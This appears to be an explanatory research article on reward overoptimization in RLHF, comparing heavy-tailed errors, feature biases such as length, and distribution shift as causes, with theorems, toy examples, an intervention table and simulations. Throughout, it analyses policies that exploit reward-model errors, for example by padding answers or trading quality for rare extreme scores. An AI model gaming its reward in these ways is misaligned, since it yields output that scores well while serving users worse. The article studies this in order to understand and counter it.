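# Experiments that separate heavy-tailed noise, bias and distribution shift as causes of reward overoptimization

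## Reward overoptimization and its three candidate explanations

Reward overoptimization occurs when developers use an imperfect score to improve a language model's answers, and the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off and then falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For language models, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Researchers agree that overoptimization happens but disagree about what kind of error in the reward model causes it. The remedy depends on the cause. Fresh training data should help a reward model that fails on unfamiliar responses, but it should do much less to correct random errors.

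### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting language models to human preferences, uses a reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers to get the base policy (in reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that produces responses). They then sample pairs of responses from the base policy, ask people which of the two is better, and fit a reward model to these judgments. Finally, they train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

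The second step rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a true reward V(x, y), and that

P(y₁ beats y₀) = σ(V(x, y₁) − V(x, y₀)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses of equal reward each win half the time. A lead of one unit wins about 73% of comparisons and a lead of two units about 88%. The reward model's score U, the proxy reward, takes the place of V in this formula, and training minimizes the average of

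−log σ(U(x, winner) − U(x, loser))

over the collected comparisons. Only differences enter this loss, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and researchers have to put U and V on a common scale before they can speak of an error X = U − V. The loss also flattens out. Once the winner leads by five units the loss is below 0.01, and the comparison carries almost no information about whether the lead should be five units or fifteen.

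### Optimizing against the reward model

In the third step, developers usually maximize the proxy reward minus a penalty:

E[U(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the base policy, and λ (most papers write β) sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the responses that π produces. If a policy produces only the top-scoring half of the base policy's output, in the original proportions, its KL divergence from the base policy is log 2 ≈ 0.7 nats. If it keeps only the top thousandth, the divergence is 6.9 nats. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the responses the reward model was trained on.

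The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(U(x,y)/λ), a closed form restated in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Lowering the penalty weight λ therefore shifts probability toward high-scoring responses exponentially fast. Developers cannot compute this policy directly because they would have to score every possible response, so they approximate it with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in many small steps.

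Best-of-N is simpler and involves no training of the policy at all. One draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the effect in terms of ranks. If u is a response's quantile in the base policy's score distribution, the kept response has density N·u^(N−1). At N = 64, half of all kept responses come from roughly the top 1 percent. The same density gives the KL divergence, because a random response has a uniformly distributed quantile:

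∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

That comes to 3.2 nats at N = 64, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, although much of the literature treats it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The gap arises when the same response is drawn more than once. If no single response has probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, so it is close to exact for long and varied answers. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derived the same bound by a different method.

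### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimization requires measuring V, and human judgments are too expensive to collect along a whole optimization curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and defined its score as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by PPO (with the KL penalty switched off in most runs) and by best-of-N, and tracked the gold score. Afterwards they shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero.

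Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two curves fit the gold score:

- best-of-N: V(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: V(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α governs the initial gain and β the later loss. Differentiating shows that the best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β), and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The best-of-N curve has some predictive support, because the team chose its form from data up to N = 1,000 and it still held when they then ran the experiment to N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite, as the authors concede. However, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve also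 fits methods that train the policy on comparisons with no separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

These curves show averages, and results for single prompts are much messier. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses, as ranked by a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. By N = 30,000 the top response was a pothole, and the gold score had recovered to 0.55.

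Larger proxies did better, and for best-of-N both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every proxy size, and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. Above that, more data brought higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clear trend in the coefficients.

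Two of their side results bear on how to read later experiments. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy reward, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimization across methods. And the KL penalty acted like early stopping: it changed where a run ended up, but at a given divergence the gold score was the same with or without it. (They warn that this could depend on their training settings.)

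The gold model labels every pair deterministically, so there is no labelling noise, and the error X can come only from the proxy's limited size, limited data and training. The experiment also excludes the gap between what labellers mark and what people actually want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied the missing scaling law for data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that, with M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows as √min{log M, K}. Their proof treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation s. A budget of K nats allows a gain of at most s√(2K). The comparisons provide information only about the responses they include, of which there are at most 2M, and the best of 2M normal draws lies only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. The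 lower of these two limits constrains the gain, so the divergence budget should grow with log M and no faster.

They tested the part of this about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they searched values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the peak gold score. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in those peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. But log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment does not really distinguish the two logarithmic forms for that proxy. It does distinguish them for the larger proxies, at least with noiseless labels.

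This law describes how high the true reward peaks but does not explain why it then falls. The ideal proxy in the proof, U, is the expected value of the true reward, V, given the comparisons. Under any policy built from the comparisons, U and V have the same average, so raising the average of U cannot lower the average of V. Real reward models depart from this ideal in some way.

### Three kinds of error

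Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Selecting for high U selects partly for high V and partly for high X, so the true reward of the selected outputs always falls somewhat short of their scores. This shortfall alone is not overoptimization, because true reward can still rise with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues show that if V and X are independent and normal, the expected V rises linearly with U, with slope Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of expected true reward, however high U goes. But their measured curves turn down, so the error must have some further property, and there are three main candidates.

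**Extreme independent errors.** Suppose X is independent of V but has a heavy tail, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. An error five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 600 draws under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, compared with about once in 3.5 million under a normal distribution. A hard enough search for high U therefore mostly finds responses of ordinary quality with an enormous X. As the search intensifies, the true reward rises at first and then falls back toward the base policy's average.

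**Errors tied to a feature.** Here X is a bias, meaning that it depends on an identifiable feature of the response and recurs wherever that feature does. The standard example is length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model can learn to score length itself, and optimization then yields padding. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects reports of other such features, including agreement with the user, the position of the answer, stylistic habits and redundant whitespace, and notes that RLHF strongly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Such a bias can do damage even if no single error is extreme, as long as the policy can produce more and more of the feature and the feature eventually lowers quality.

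**Distribution shift.** Under this explanation, the reward model's errors grow as the optimized policy's responses move away from the base policy's responses, on which the reward model was trained. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the reward model that best fits human preferences on the base policy's responses generally differs from the one that best fits them on the current policy's responses, unless the network can represent the true reward exactly. Standard RLHF converges on the first model, but optimizing the current policy requires the second. Collecting more comparisons from the base policy does not close the gap, even with unlimited data. The shift is milder under best-of-N, since every candidate still comes from the base policy. But at N = 60,000, the base policy produces a response like the selected one only about once in 60,000 tries, so a training set of 90,000 comparisons spread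 over many prompts contains almost nothing like it.

Gao and colleagues favored distribution shift as the explanation. They interpreted part of the shortfall in α as ordinary noise and expected failures outside the training distribution to account for most of β, but they did not test this attribution.

All three causes can operate at once, and they overlap enough to be hard to tell apart. Gao and colleagues illustrate distribution shift with a length bias: longer answers are better within the training data, and the proxy extrapolates this relation past the length at which it breaks down. Whether to call that a bias or a shift is partly a matter of taste. Bias can also look like heavy-tailed noise. If response lengths follow a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed, and the reward model adds a fixed bonus per word, then X is heavy-tailed even though there is nothing random about it.

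### Light tails, and overoptimization anyway

Kwa and colleagues examined open reward models and judged their scores, U, to be light-tailed. This does not strictly imply that the error X is also light-tailed, but X could be heavy-tailed only if it and the true reward V cancelled in an odd way. Kwa and colleagues had also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of V, optimization can raise V without limit. Together, these findings imply that overoptimization should not occur, but Gao and colleagues had measured it.

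A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives two ways the heavy-tail explanation could still be correct. First, stronger search methods might find heavy tails in the open models, which is difficult to rule out because there are far too many possible token sequences to check. Second, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not, in which case the two findings concern different models and do not conflict. This second possibility looks weaker now, because Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also observed overoptimization using only open models, and some of it persisted after four rounds of fresh data and retraining. However, their reward models were not the ones whose tails Kwa and colleagues examined, so the possibility has not been ruled out.

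The explanation that Kwa and colleagues favour gives up independence instead. If the responses with large positive errors also tend to be bad responses, light tails offer no protection. They suggest that a policy optimized for high error may activate features in the reward model that are undesirable by the true standard. A toy example of theirs shows how little it takes. Let V be standard normal, and let X be normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of V and the errors are light-tailed, but the highest scores all go to middling responses, because only those have any error to lift them. (The paper gives the limiting value of V as 0. It should be 1, since within the noisy band a better response needs less luck to reach a given score, but the gain is capped in either case.)

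Gui and colleagues extend the same idea to show that true reward can decline. They prove that when the error is normal but its spread varies with the true reward V, best-of-N converges on the value of V where the spread is widest. If bad responses have the noisiest scores, enough selection does worse than picking at random. In simulations with the spread largest at low V, true reward had clearly turned down by N = 512 in four of six settings, and the worst setting lost 1.94 standard deviations.

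So dependence between X and V is enough to produce overoptimization, even without a heavy tail. That dependence can have different causes. A length bias creates it if padded answers are both overrated and poor. Distribution shift creates it if the policy drifts into strange responses that the reward model overrates. In the simulations of Gui and colleagues, it comes from random error that is larger for worse answers, without a biased feature or a distribution shift.

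## What each explanation predicts

All three explanations predict that the proxy reward climbs while the true reward rises and then falls, so a curve of that shape is weak evidence for any one of them. Their predictions differ on how far the true reward can fall and which changes to the setup would move its peak.

### Independent errors with heavy tails

The heavy-tail explanation rests mainly on theorems by Kwa and colleagues. Some cover training with a KL penalty, and others cover a simpler form of optimization that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold.

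In the KL setting, Theorem 1 states that if the proxy reward U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε from the original. The proof constructs this distribution by choosing a high score t and raising the total probability of all scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. Those scores are all at least t, so they contribute at least c to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). Because the tail is heavy, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

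Under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scores above 1,000 occur about once in 900 million draws. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains about 15 points of average proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 draws gains the same 15 points at 0.0003 nats. Under a normal distribution, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

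The theorem does not require the error to be independent of the true reward. If V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy also has nearly the same average V (Theorem 2), so the proxy reward rises sharply while the true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Their Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

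The existence of such a policy doesn't mean that training will find it. A policy learns only from responses it samples, and it is unlikely to sample one that appears once in 900 million draws. Kwa and colleagues concede that the outcome depends on how training unfolds, and they think a fixed penalty weight will more often let the proxy reward and the KL divergence grow together. They are more worried about a cap on the divergence. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the proxy reward is large, lowering quality reduces it far less than exploiting less often does, so the policy gives up quality.

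Best-of-N needs about 9 million draws to return a one-in-900-million response 1% of the time, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 15 nats instead of 0.15. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a general bound. If the reward's tail is no heavier than e^(−x^θ), best-of-N can raise the reward only on the order of (log N)^(1/θ). This covers some heavy tails (those with θ below 1) but not power laws such as Student's t. It also limits only how high the score can go, so the true reward can still fall back to its starting value.

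Theorem 4 says that the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weight λ goes to zero, provided that X and V are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. The printed statement omits independence, but Kwa and colleagues list it as a requirement later in the paper. The optimal policy weights each response by e^(U/λ) = e^(V/λ) · e^(X/λ), and the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V when X is independent of V. The policy therefore has the same distribution of V as if developers had optimized V directly. This argument needs the average of e^(X/λ) to be finite, which is true of normal errors for every λ. Exponential tails also count as light, but with them no optimal policy exists once λ falls below the scale of the tail, so the theorem needs tails thinner than any exponential.

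In the threshold model, Theorems 5 and 6 concern the average of V among responses with U above t. Both require X and V to be independent and V to have a finite mean.

Theorem 5 requires the error to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one error does. It also requires the tail of V to be thinner than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions, the average true reward above the threshold returns to the base policy's average as t grows. The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges and shows that only one matters in the limit. In that range, responses with high V are barely more likely to clear the threshold than responses with low V. For example, if the error's tail falls as 1/x³, a response with V = 3 clears a threshold of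 100 only about 10% more often than a response with V = 0, and a threshold of 1,000 less than 1% more often.

Theorem 6 instead assumes that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t increases and that V has no upper limit. The average true reward above the threshold then grows without bound as the threshold rises. For any level c, the proof compares responses with V below c to those with V above c + 1, and shows that the lower group's share of passing responses goes to zero. With standard normal error and a threshold of 10, a response with V = 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0.

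Exponential tails fall between the two theorems, since there P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) settles at a constant between zero and one.

### Three outcomes when the true reward is bounded

Gui and colleagues cover that middle case, for a true reward that lies between fixed limits and an error independent of it. Let p be the density of the error, and let κ be the limit of −d/dx log p(x) as x grows, in other words the rate at which the log-density falls far out in the tail. They prove that, as the score u rises,

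E[V | U = u] → E[V · e^(κV)] / E[e^(κV)],

where the averages on the right are over the base policy's responses. An observer can explain an extreme score by a large error or by a somewhat smaller error plus a better response. Each unit of true reward saves one unit of error, and that saving is worth κ nats of likelihood. For normal errors κ is infinite, and only the best responses remain plausible. For Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, κ is a positive constant and the expected true reward levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. For Student's t, Pareto and lognormal errors κ is zero, so an extreme score carries no information about quality and the expected true reward returns to the base policy's average.

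The simplest example has V equal to 0 or 1 with even odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response with score u is a good one are p(u − 1)/p(u). The chance that V = 1 is then:

| Score | Normal error (s.d. 1) | Laplace error (scale 1) | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

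At a score of 3, the Laplace and Student's t columns are nearly the same, so researchers whose experiment only reached such scores would have trouble telling a plateau from a coming collapse. In the t column, the chance of a good response peaks at 76%, at a score of about 2.3, and then declines.

For best-of-N, Gui and colleagues computed that the best number of draws in this example is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the noise scale from 1 to 3 barely changes these numbers. The decline after the peak is slow. By their approximation for large N, with the corrections they report, the kept response with three degrees of freedom is good about 66% of the time at N = 100, 58% at N = 1,000 and 52% at N = 100,000. So the heavy-tail explanation can predict an early peak followed by a long, flattening decline. A more accurate proxy makes the decline later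 and milder but doesn't eliminate it.

The same paper proves how far the light-tailed case extends. If the log-density of an independent error is concave, as it is for normal, Laplace and logistic errors, the expected true reward never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of V. It therefore never falls under best-of-N as N grows. If the log-density is not concave, the expected value falls over part of the score range for some two-valued true reward.

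The heavy-tail explanation is hard to refute if heavy-tailed errors are rare. Suppose nearly all errors are normal and a small fraction η comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. The true reward still returns to the base average eventually, but at N draws the rare errors can change it by at most about Nη times the range of V. If one error in 10,000 is heavy-tailed, the true reward under best-of-100 changes by no more than 1% of that range. A curve that keeps rising up to the largest N tested therefore limits how common extreme errors can be, but doesn't show that they are absent.

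The explanation does make one prediction that is easy to refute. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where excessive optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful, and prove that the tail of the error decides between them. But "harmful" could mean worse than the peak or worse than no optimization at all, and independent errors allow only the former. If X is independent of V, a better response is always at least as likely to get a high score as a worse one. Any method that favors responses purely by their proxy reward will then select responses that are, on average, at least as good as the base policy's. This holds for best-of-N, for thresholds and for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, however heavy the tail. If true reward falls clearly below its starting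 level, the errors are not independent. (Policies trained by PPO only approximate the optimal one and may degrade for other reasons, so the test is cleanest with best-of-N.)

### Bias without a heavy tail

A bias can produce the whole rise and fall with no extreme errors. Let each response have two independent features, q and l, both standard normal under the base policy. Think of q as substance and l as length relative to the average. The reward model adds them up, but very long and very short answers are both worse:

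U = q + l and V = q − 0.1 l².

With a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy multiplies the base policy's probabilities by e^(aU), where a = 1/λ. This shifts the means of q and l from 0 to a and leaves their variances at 1. Each shift costs a²/2 nats, so the KL divergence is a². The average of l² rises from 1 to a² + 1, and the true reward changes by

a − 0.1a².

The gain peaks at 2.5 when a = 5, falls to zero at a = 10, and reaches −7.5 at a = 15. Because a is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain follows exactly the d(α − βd) curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-N data, with α = 1 and β = 0.1. A good fit to that form therefore cannot show that heavy tails are involved.

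The failure here arises because l enters both the error and the true reward, making them dependent. The tails are harmless, since the proxy reward is exactly normal and the error, l + 0.1 l², has an exponential tail. An experimenter who measured only the distribution of scores would see nothing wrong.

The gain in this example peaks at 25 nats, which best-of-N would need about 200 billion draws to reach. The peak's location depends on the coefficient of the length penalty. If the penalty is 0.5 l² instead of 0.1 l², the gain peaks at 1 nat, which takes about six draws, and falls to zero at 4 nats.

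A bias in the reward model does not cause overoptimization by itself. Suppose length has no effect on quality, so that V = q. The gain in true reward is then a, at a KL divergence of a² nats, compared with a²/2 nats for a proxy that scores q alone. Half the divergence goes to useless length, but the true reward never falls. If length does harm in fixed proportion, say V = q − 0.5 l, the gain is a/2 and the true reward still never falls. With normally distributed features, the true reward rises and then falls only if the harm grows faster than the feature does. A reward model's bias toward long answers can therefore explain slow progress, but it does not explain overoptimization unless the harm from length grows in this way.

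True reward can also start to fall when a rare type of response triggers the bias. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Their true rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the base policy produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The proxy puts 60% of its weight on the true reward and 40% on a spurious score, which is 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 respectively. The proxy rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response scores slightly higher than the best one. The proxy still correlates positively with true reward across samples from the base policy, because the worst response is rare.

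Best-of-N on these numbers follows

V(N) = 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.98^N − 0.3 · 0.49^N.

The average true reward starts at 0.743, peaks at 0.844 with four draws, falls below its starting value at 19 draws and approaches 0.4 with more. Independent errors could never push the average below its starting value, but here it falls well below, even though no error exceeds 0.24.

If bias is the cause, the feature should also increase as optimization proceeds. In the example with q and l, responses with proxy reward u have an average l of u/2, so on average half of each point gained comes from length. Subtracting l from the proxy makes the same optimization raise only q, and the decline disappears.

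### A reward model outside its training data

The argument of Ackermann and colleagues that even unlimited data from the base policy leaves the reward model wrong for a later one comes down to an inequality. Write L_π(θ) for the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses from policy π. If θ₀ minimizes this loss for the base policy π₀, and θ_π minimizes it for the current policy π, then

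L_π(θ₀) ≥ L_π(θ_π),

and a gap can remain only under misspecification, meaning that no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. If some setting did, it would minimize both losses.

Limited data causes a milder version of the same problem. Even a reward model that could represent the true reward will be wrong about kinds of responses it has hardly seen. More comparisons from the base policy would gradually correct these errors, but not those caused by misspecification.

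The inequality shows that the reward model fits the current policy worse than it could. It does not show that true reward falls. For that, a small change to the earlier example helps. Let

V = q + l − 0.1 l²,

so that some extra length is good and too much is bad, and suppose the reward model can only add up weighted features. Fitted by least squares (simpler here than the Bradley-Terry loss) to unlimited data from the base policy, it gives q and l a weight of 1 each. Near the average length that is the right slope. The optimized policy's gain is then 2a − 0.1a², which peaks at a = 10 and is gone at a = 20.

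Refitting the model on responses whose average length is m changes the weight on l to 1 − 0.2m. The weight is zero at m = 5, the length with the highest true reward, and negative at larger m. A reward model regularly refit on the policy's current responses would therefore stop rewarding length when the average reaches that optimum.

The curve has the same form as under bias, and in both cases the policy becomes too long-winded. But in this example the labels are correct and the reward model extrapolates badly from them. In the bias example, a linear model trained on correct labels would have given l no weight, so the preference for length must have come from the labels or from a fault in training. If it came from the labels, new comparisons by the same labelers would reproduce it. This is probably the most useful difference between the two explanations, because an experimenter can act on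 it.

Ackermann and colleagues demonstrated the shift mechanism in a toy problem. The policy chooses a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over that square, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, which is too small to represent the surface. The true reward first improved and then worsened, as the reward model grew less accurate at ranking the points the policy was now choosing. After every 200,000 samples they retrained the reward model on the original comparisons, but gave each pair (y₁, y₂) the weight

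π(y₁)π(y₂) / (π₀(y₁)π₀(y₂)),

so that pairs typical of the current policy counted for more. The policy came close to the optimum in three rounds with no new labels. Since the responses and labels stayed the same, neither better labels nor more data can explain the repair. The authors chose a reward model that was too small, however, so the demonstration shows that shift can cause overoptimization and not how often it does in language models.

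Ackermann and colleagues also cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which shows theoretically that, under distribution shift, a reward model with low training error can still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning a true reward far below the best achievable. For example, if a reward model badly overrates a type of response that makes up one in 10,000 of the base policy's outputs, the mistake adds almost nothing to its average training error. But a policy that produces only that type can have a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the base policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likens the problem to selective inference, where researchers choose what to test after looking at the data.

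In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove a limit on the average error under the new policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, this average, in absolute value, is at most the root-mean-square error on the training distribution times √(1 + χ²). Here χ² measures how far the new distribution has moved from the training distribution, and it gives much more weight than the KL divergence to responses that have become far more common.

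When best-of-N uses the same prompts and policy that supplied the training data, the multiplier is N/√(2N − 1), or about √(N/2). A training error of 0.02 then allows an average error of up to 0.11 at N = 64 and 0.45 at N = 1,000. Beyond about 5,000 draws, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the error. The proof uses only the size of the error, so it applies equally to random errors and biases. An average error that grows with distance from the base policy is therefore not specific evidence of distribution shift.

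### Cases that fit more than one explanation

Random error can imitate a bias if its size depends on quality. Gui and colleagues' result for normal errors of unequal variance, under which best-of-N converges on the level of true reward with the noisiest scores, comes from the form of the normal density. For a response with true reward v and noise of standard deviation s, the log-density at score u is

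−(u − v)²/(2s²) − log s + constant.

At high scores the dominant term is −u²/(2s²), which depends on the noise and not on v. The true reward enters only through uv/s², which grows more slowly. If V is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise has standard deviation 1 for good responses and 1.5 for bad ones, the chance that a response is good is 69% at a score of 2, 60% at 3, 12% at 5 and 2% at 6. The true reward falls far below the base average, as it can under a bias, but here there is no biased feature to subtract from the score.

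The counterexample in a footnote of Kwa and colleagues' paper, where only responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have any error, works in much the same way. Responses outside this band score above 10 only if their true reward is above 10, which happens about once in 10²³ draws. Responses inside the band reach that score about four times in 10 million draws, because their noise has a standard deviation of 2. Within the band, each extra unit of true reward multiplies the chance of a very high score t by roughly e^(t/4), so the true reward levels off at the top of the band instead of collapsing, as it does when the noisiest scores are at the bottom.

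Dependence between the error and the true reward can reverse the role of the tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case where large errors tend to occur with small values of the true reward. In this case, optimization drives the true reward to zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Tail measurements are therefore hard to interpret without some knowledge of how the error and the true reward vary together.

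For best-of-N, there is also a limit on what any single curve can reveal. Let Q(r) be the average true reward of base-policy responses at quantile r of the proxy reward. The average true reward of the kept response is

∫₀¹ Q(r) · N·r^(N−1) dr,

so the number of draws matters only through Q. As Gui and colleagues prove, the best-of-N curve cannot have more turns than Q has. Two causes that produce the same Q produce the same curve at every N, and no amount of extra sampling will separate them. The experimenter has to change the error, the features, the training data or the optimizer.

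The table lists what should happen to the true-reward curve if only one cause is present and everything else stays fixed. "Heavy tails" means heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward. The entries for new comparisons under heavy tails assume that retraining replaces old random errors with new ones of the same kind. If retraining instead corrects the extreme errors, comparisons from the current policy would also help under heavy tails, and the contrast with distribution shift would be weaker.

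| Intervention | Heavy tails | Bias tied to a feature | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the error a normal shape with the same variance, independent of V | Decline disappears | Not applicable unless the bias is removed as well | Not applicable unless the shift error is removed as well |
| Select by the lower of two scores with independent random errors | Peak comes much later | No change if both scores share the bias | Helps only where the two reward models extrapolate differently |
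| Balance the feature in the training data, or subtract its effect from the score | No change | Decline disappears | Helps only if the policy drifts along that feature |
| Add comparisons from the base policy | Little change | No change if the labels carry the bias | Later peak if data was scarce, no change if the network cannot represent V |
| Add comparisons from the current policy, with the same labelers | Little change | No change if the labels carry the bias | Decline shrinks or disappears |
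| Reweight existing comparisons toward the current policy | Little change | No change if the labels carry the bias | Later peak, as long as the data contains similar responses |
| Raise N far past the peak | True reward sinks toward the base average and never below it | True reward can fall well below the base average | True reward can fall below the base average if the top scores go to poor responses of a kind rare in training |
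| Compress high scores without changing their order, with best-of-N | No change | No change | No change |
| Compress high scores without changing their order, with a KL penalty | Very rare, extreme responses stop paying off | Decline remains if more of the feature still raises the score | Decline remains if the policy can still move into unfamiliar responses |

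## Adding noise of known shape to the proxy reward

The most direct test of the heavy-tail explanation is to add heavy-tailed noise to a reward deliberately. Experimenters treat a reward they trust as the true reward V, add an error X from a chosen distribution, and optimize a policy against the proxy U = V + X while recording V. They then repeat the run, changing only the error distribution. If V declines with t-distributed errors but not with normal ones, the heavy tail caused the decline. Such a result shows that heavy tails are enough to cause overoptimization, but not that the errors of real reward models have heavy tails.

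The result also depends on whether a response keeps the same noise value or gets a new one each time it is scored. If the experimenters draw a fresh X for every scoring, best-of-N favors responses that happened to get a high X, because it scores each response only once. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average of U, and fresh noise with mean zero doesn't change that average under any policy. The noise makes training slower and less stable, but the best policy is still the one that would be best under V alone. A policy can exploit an error only if the same text receives the same error every time.

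### Simulations with random numbers

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N without a language model. They drew V from a normal distribution or a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, in both cases with a standard deviation of 2. They drew X independently from a normal distribution, a t-distribution with three or five degrees of freedom, a lognormal distribution, or a Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite. Except in the Lévy case, X had a standard deviation of 1, so true reward made up four-fifths of the proxy's variance. They raised N from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials.

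With normal errors, V rose throughout the range of N tested. In five of the six combinations with t or lognormal errors, V peaked at roughly 100 to 1,000 draws and then declined. The exception combined the t-distributed V with t errors that had five degrees of freedom. Kwa and colleagues put its peak at around 100,000 draws, which is past the largest N they list, so the simulation is weak evidence for a decline there. With Lévy errors, V never rose clearly above zero, because even a small sample tends to contain an error big enough to determine which draw is selected.

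With only a hundred trials, each point on the curve has a standard error of 0.2 if the selected V has a standard deviation of about 2, so the positions of the peaks are rough. The theorem also doesn't cover one of the five declines used to illustrate it. A t-distribution has a heavier tail than any lognormal, so when V follows the t-distribution and X the lognormal, the most extreme scores must eventually come from high V, and true reward should start rising again. With a standard lognormal rescaled to unit variance, that would take more than 10⁶⁰ draws, so the trend in the limit can be the opposite of the trend at any feasible N.

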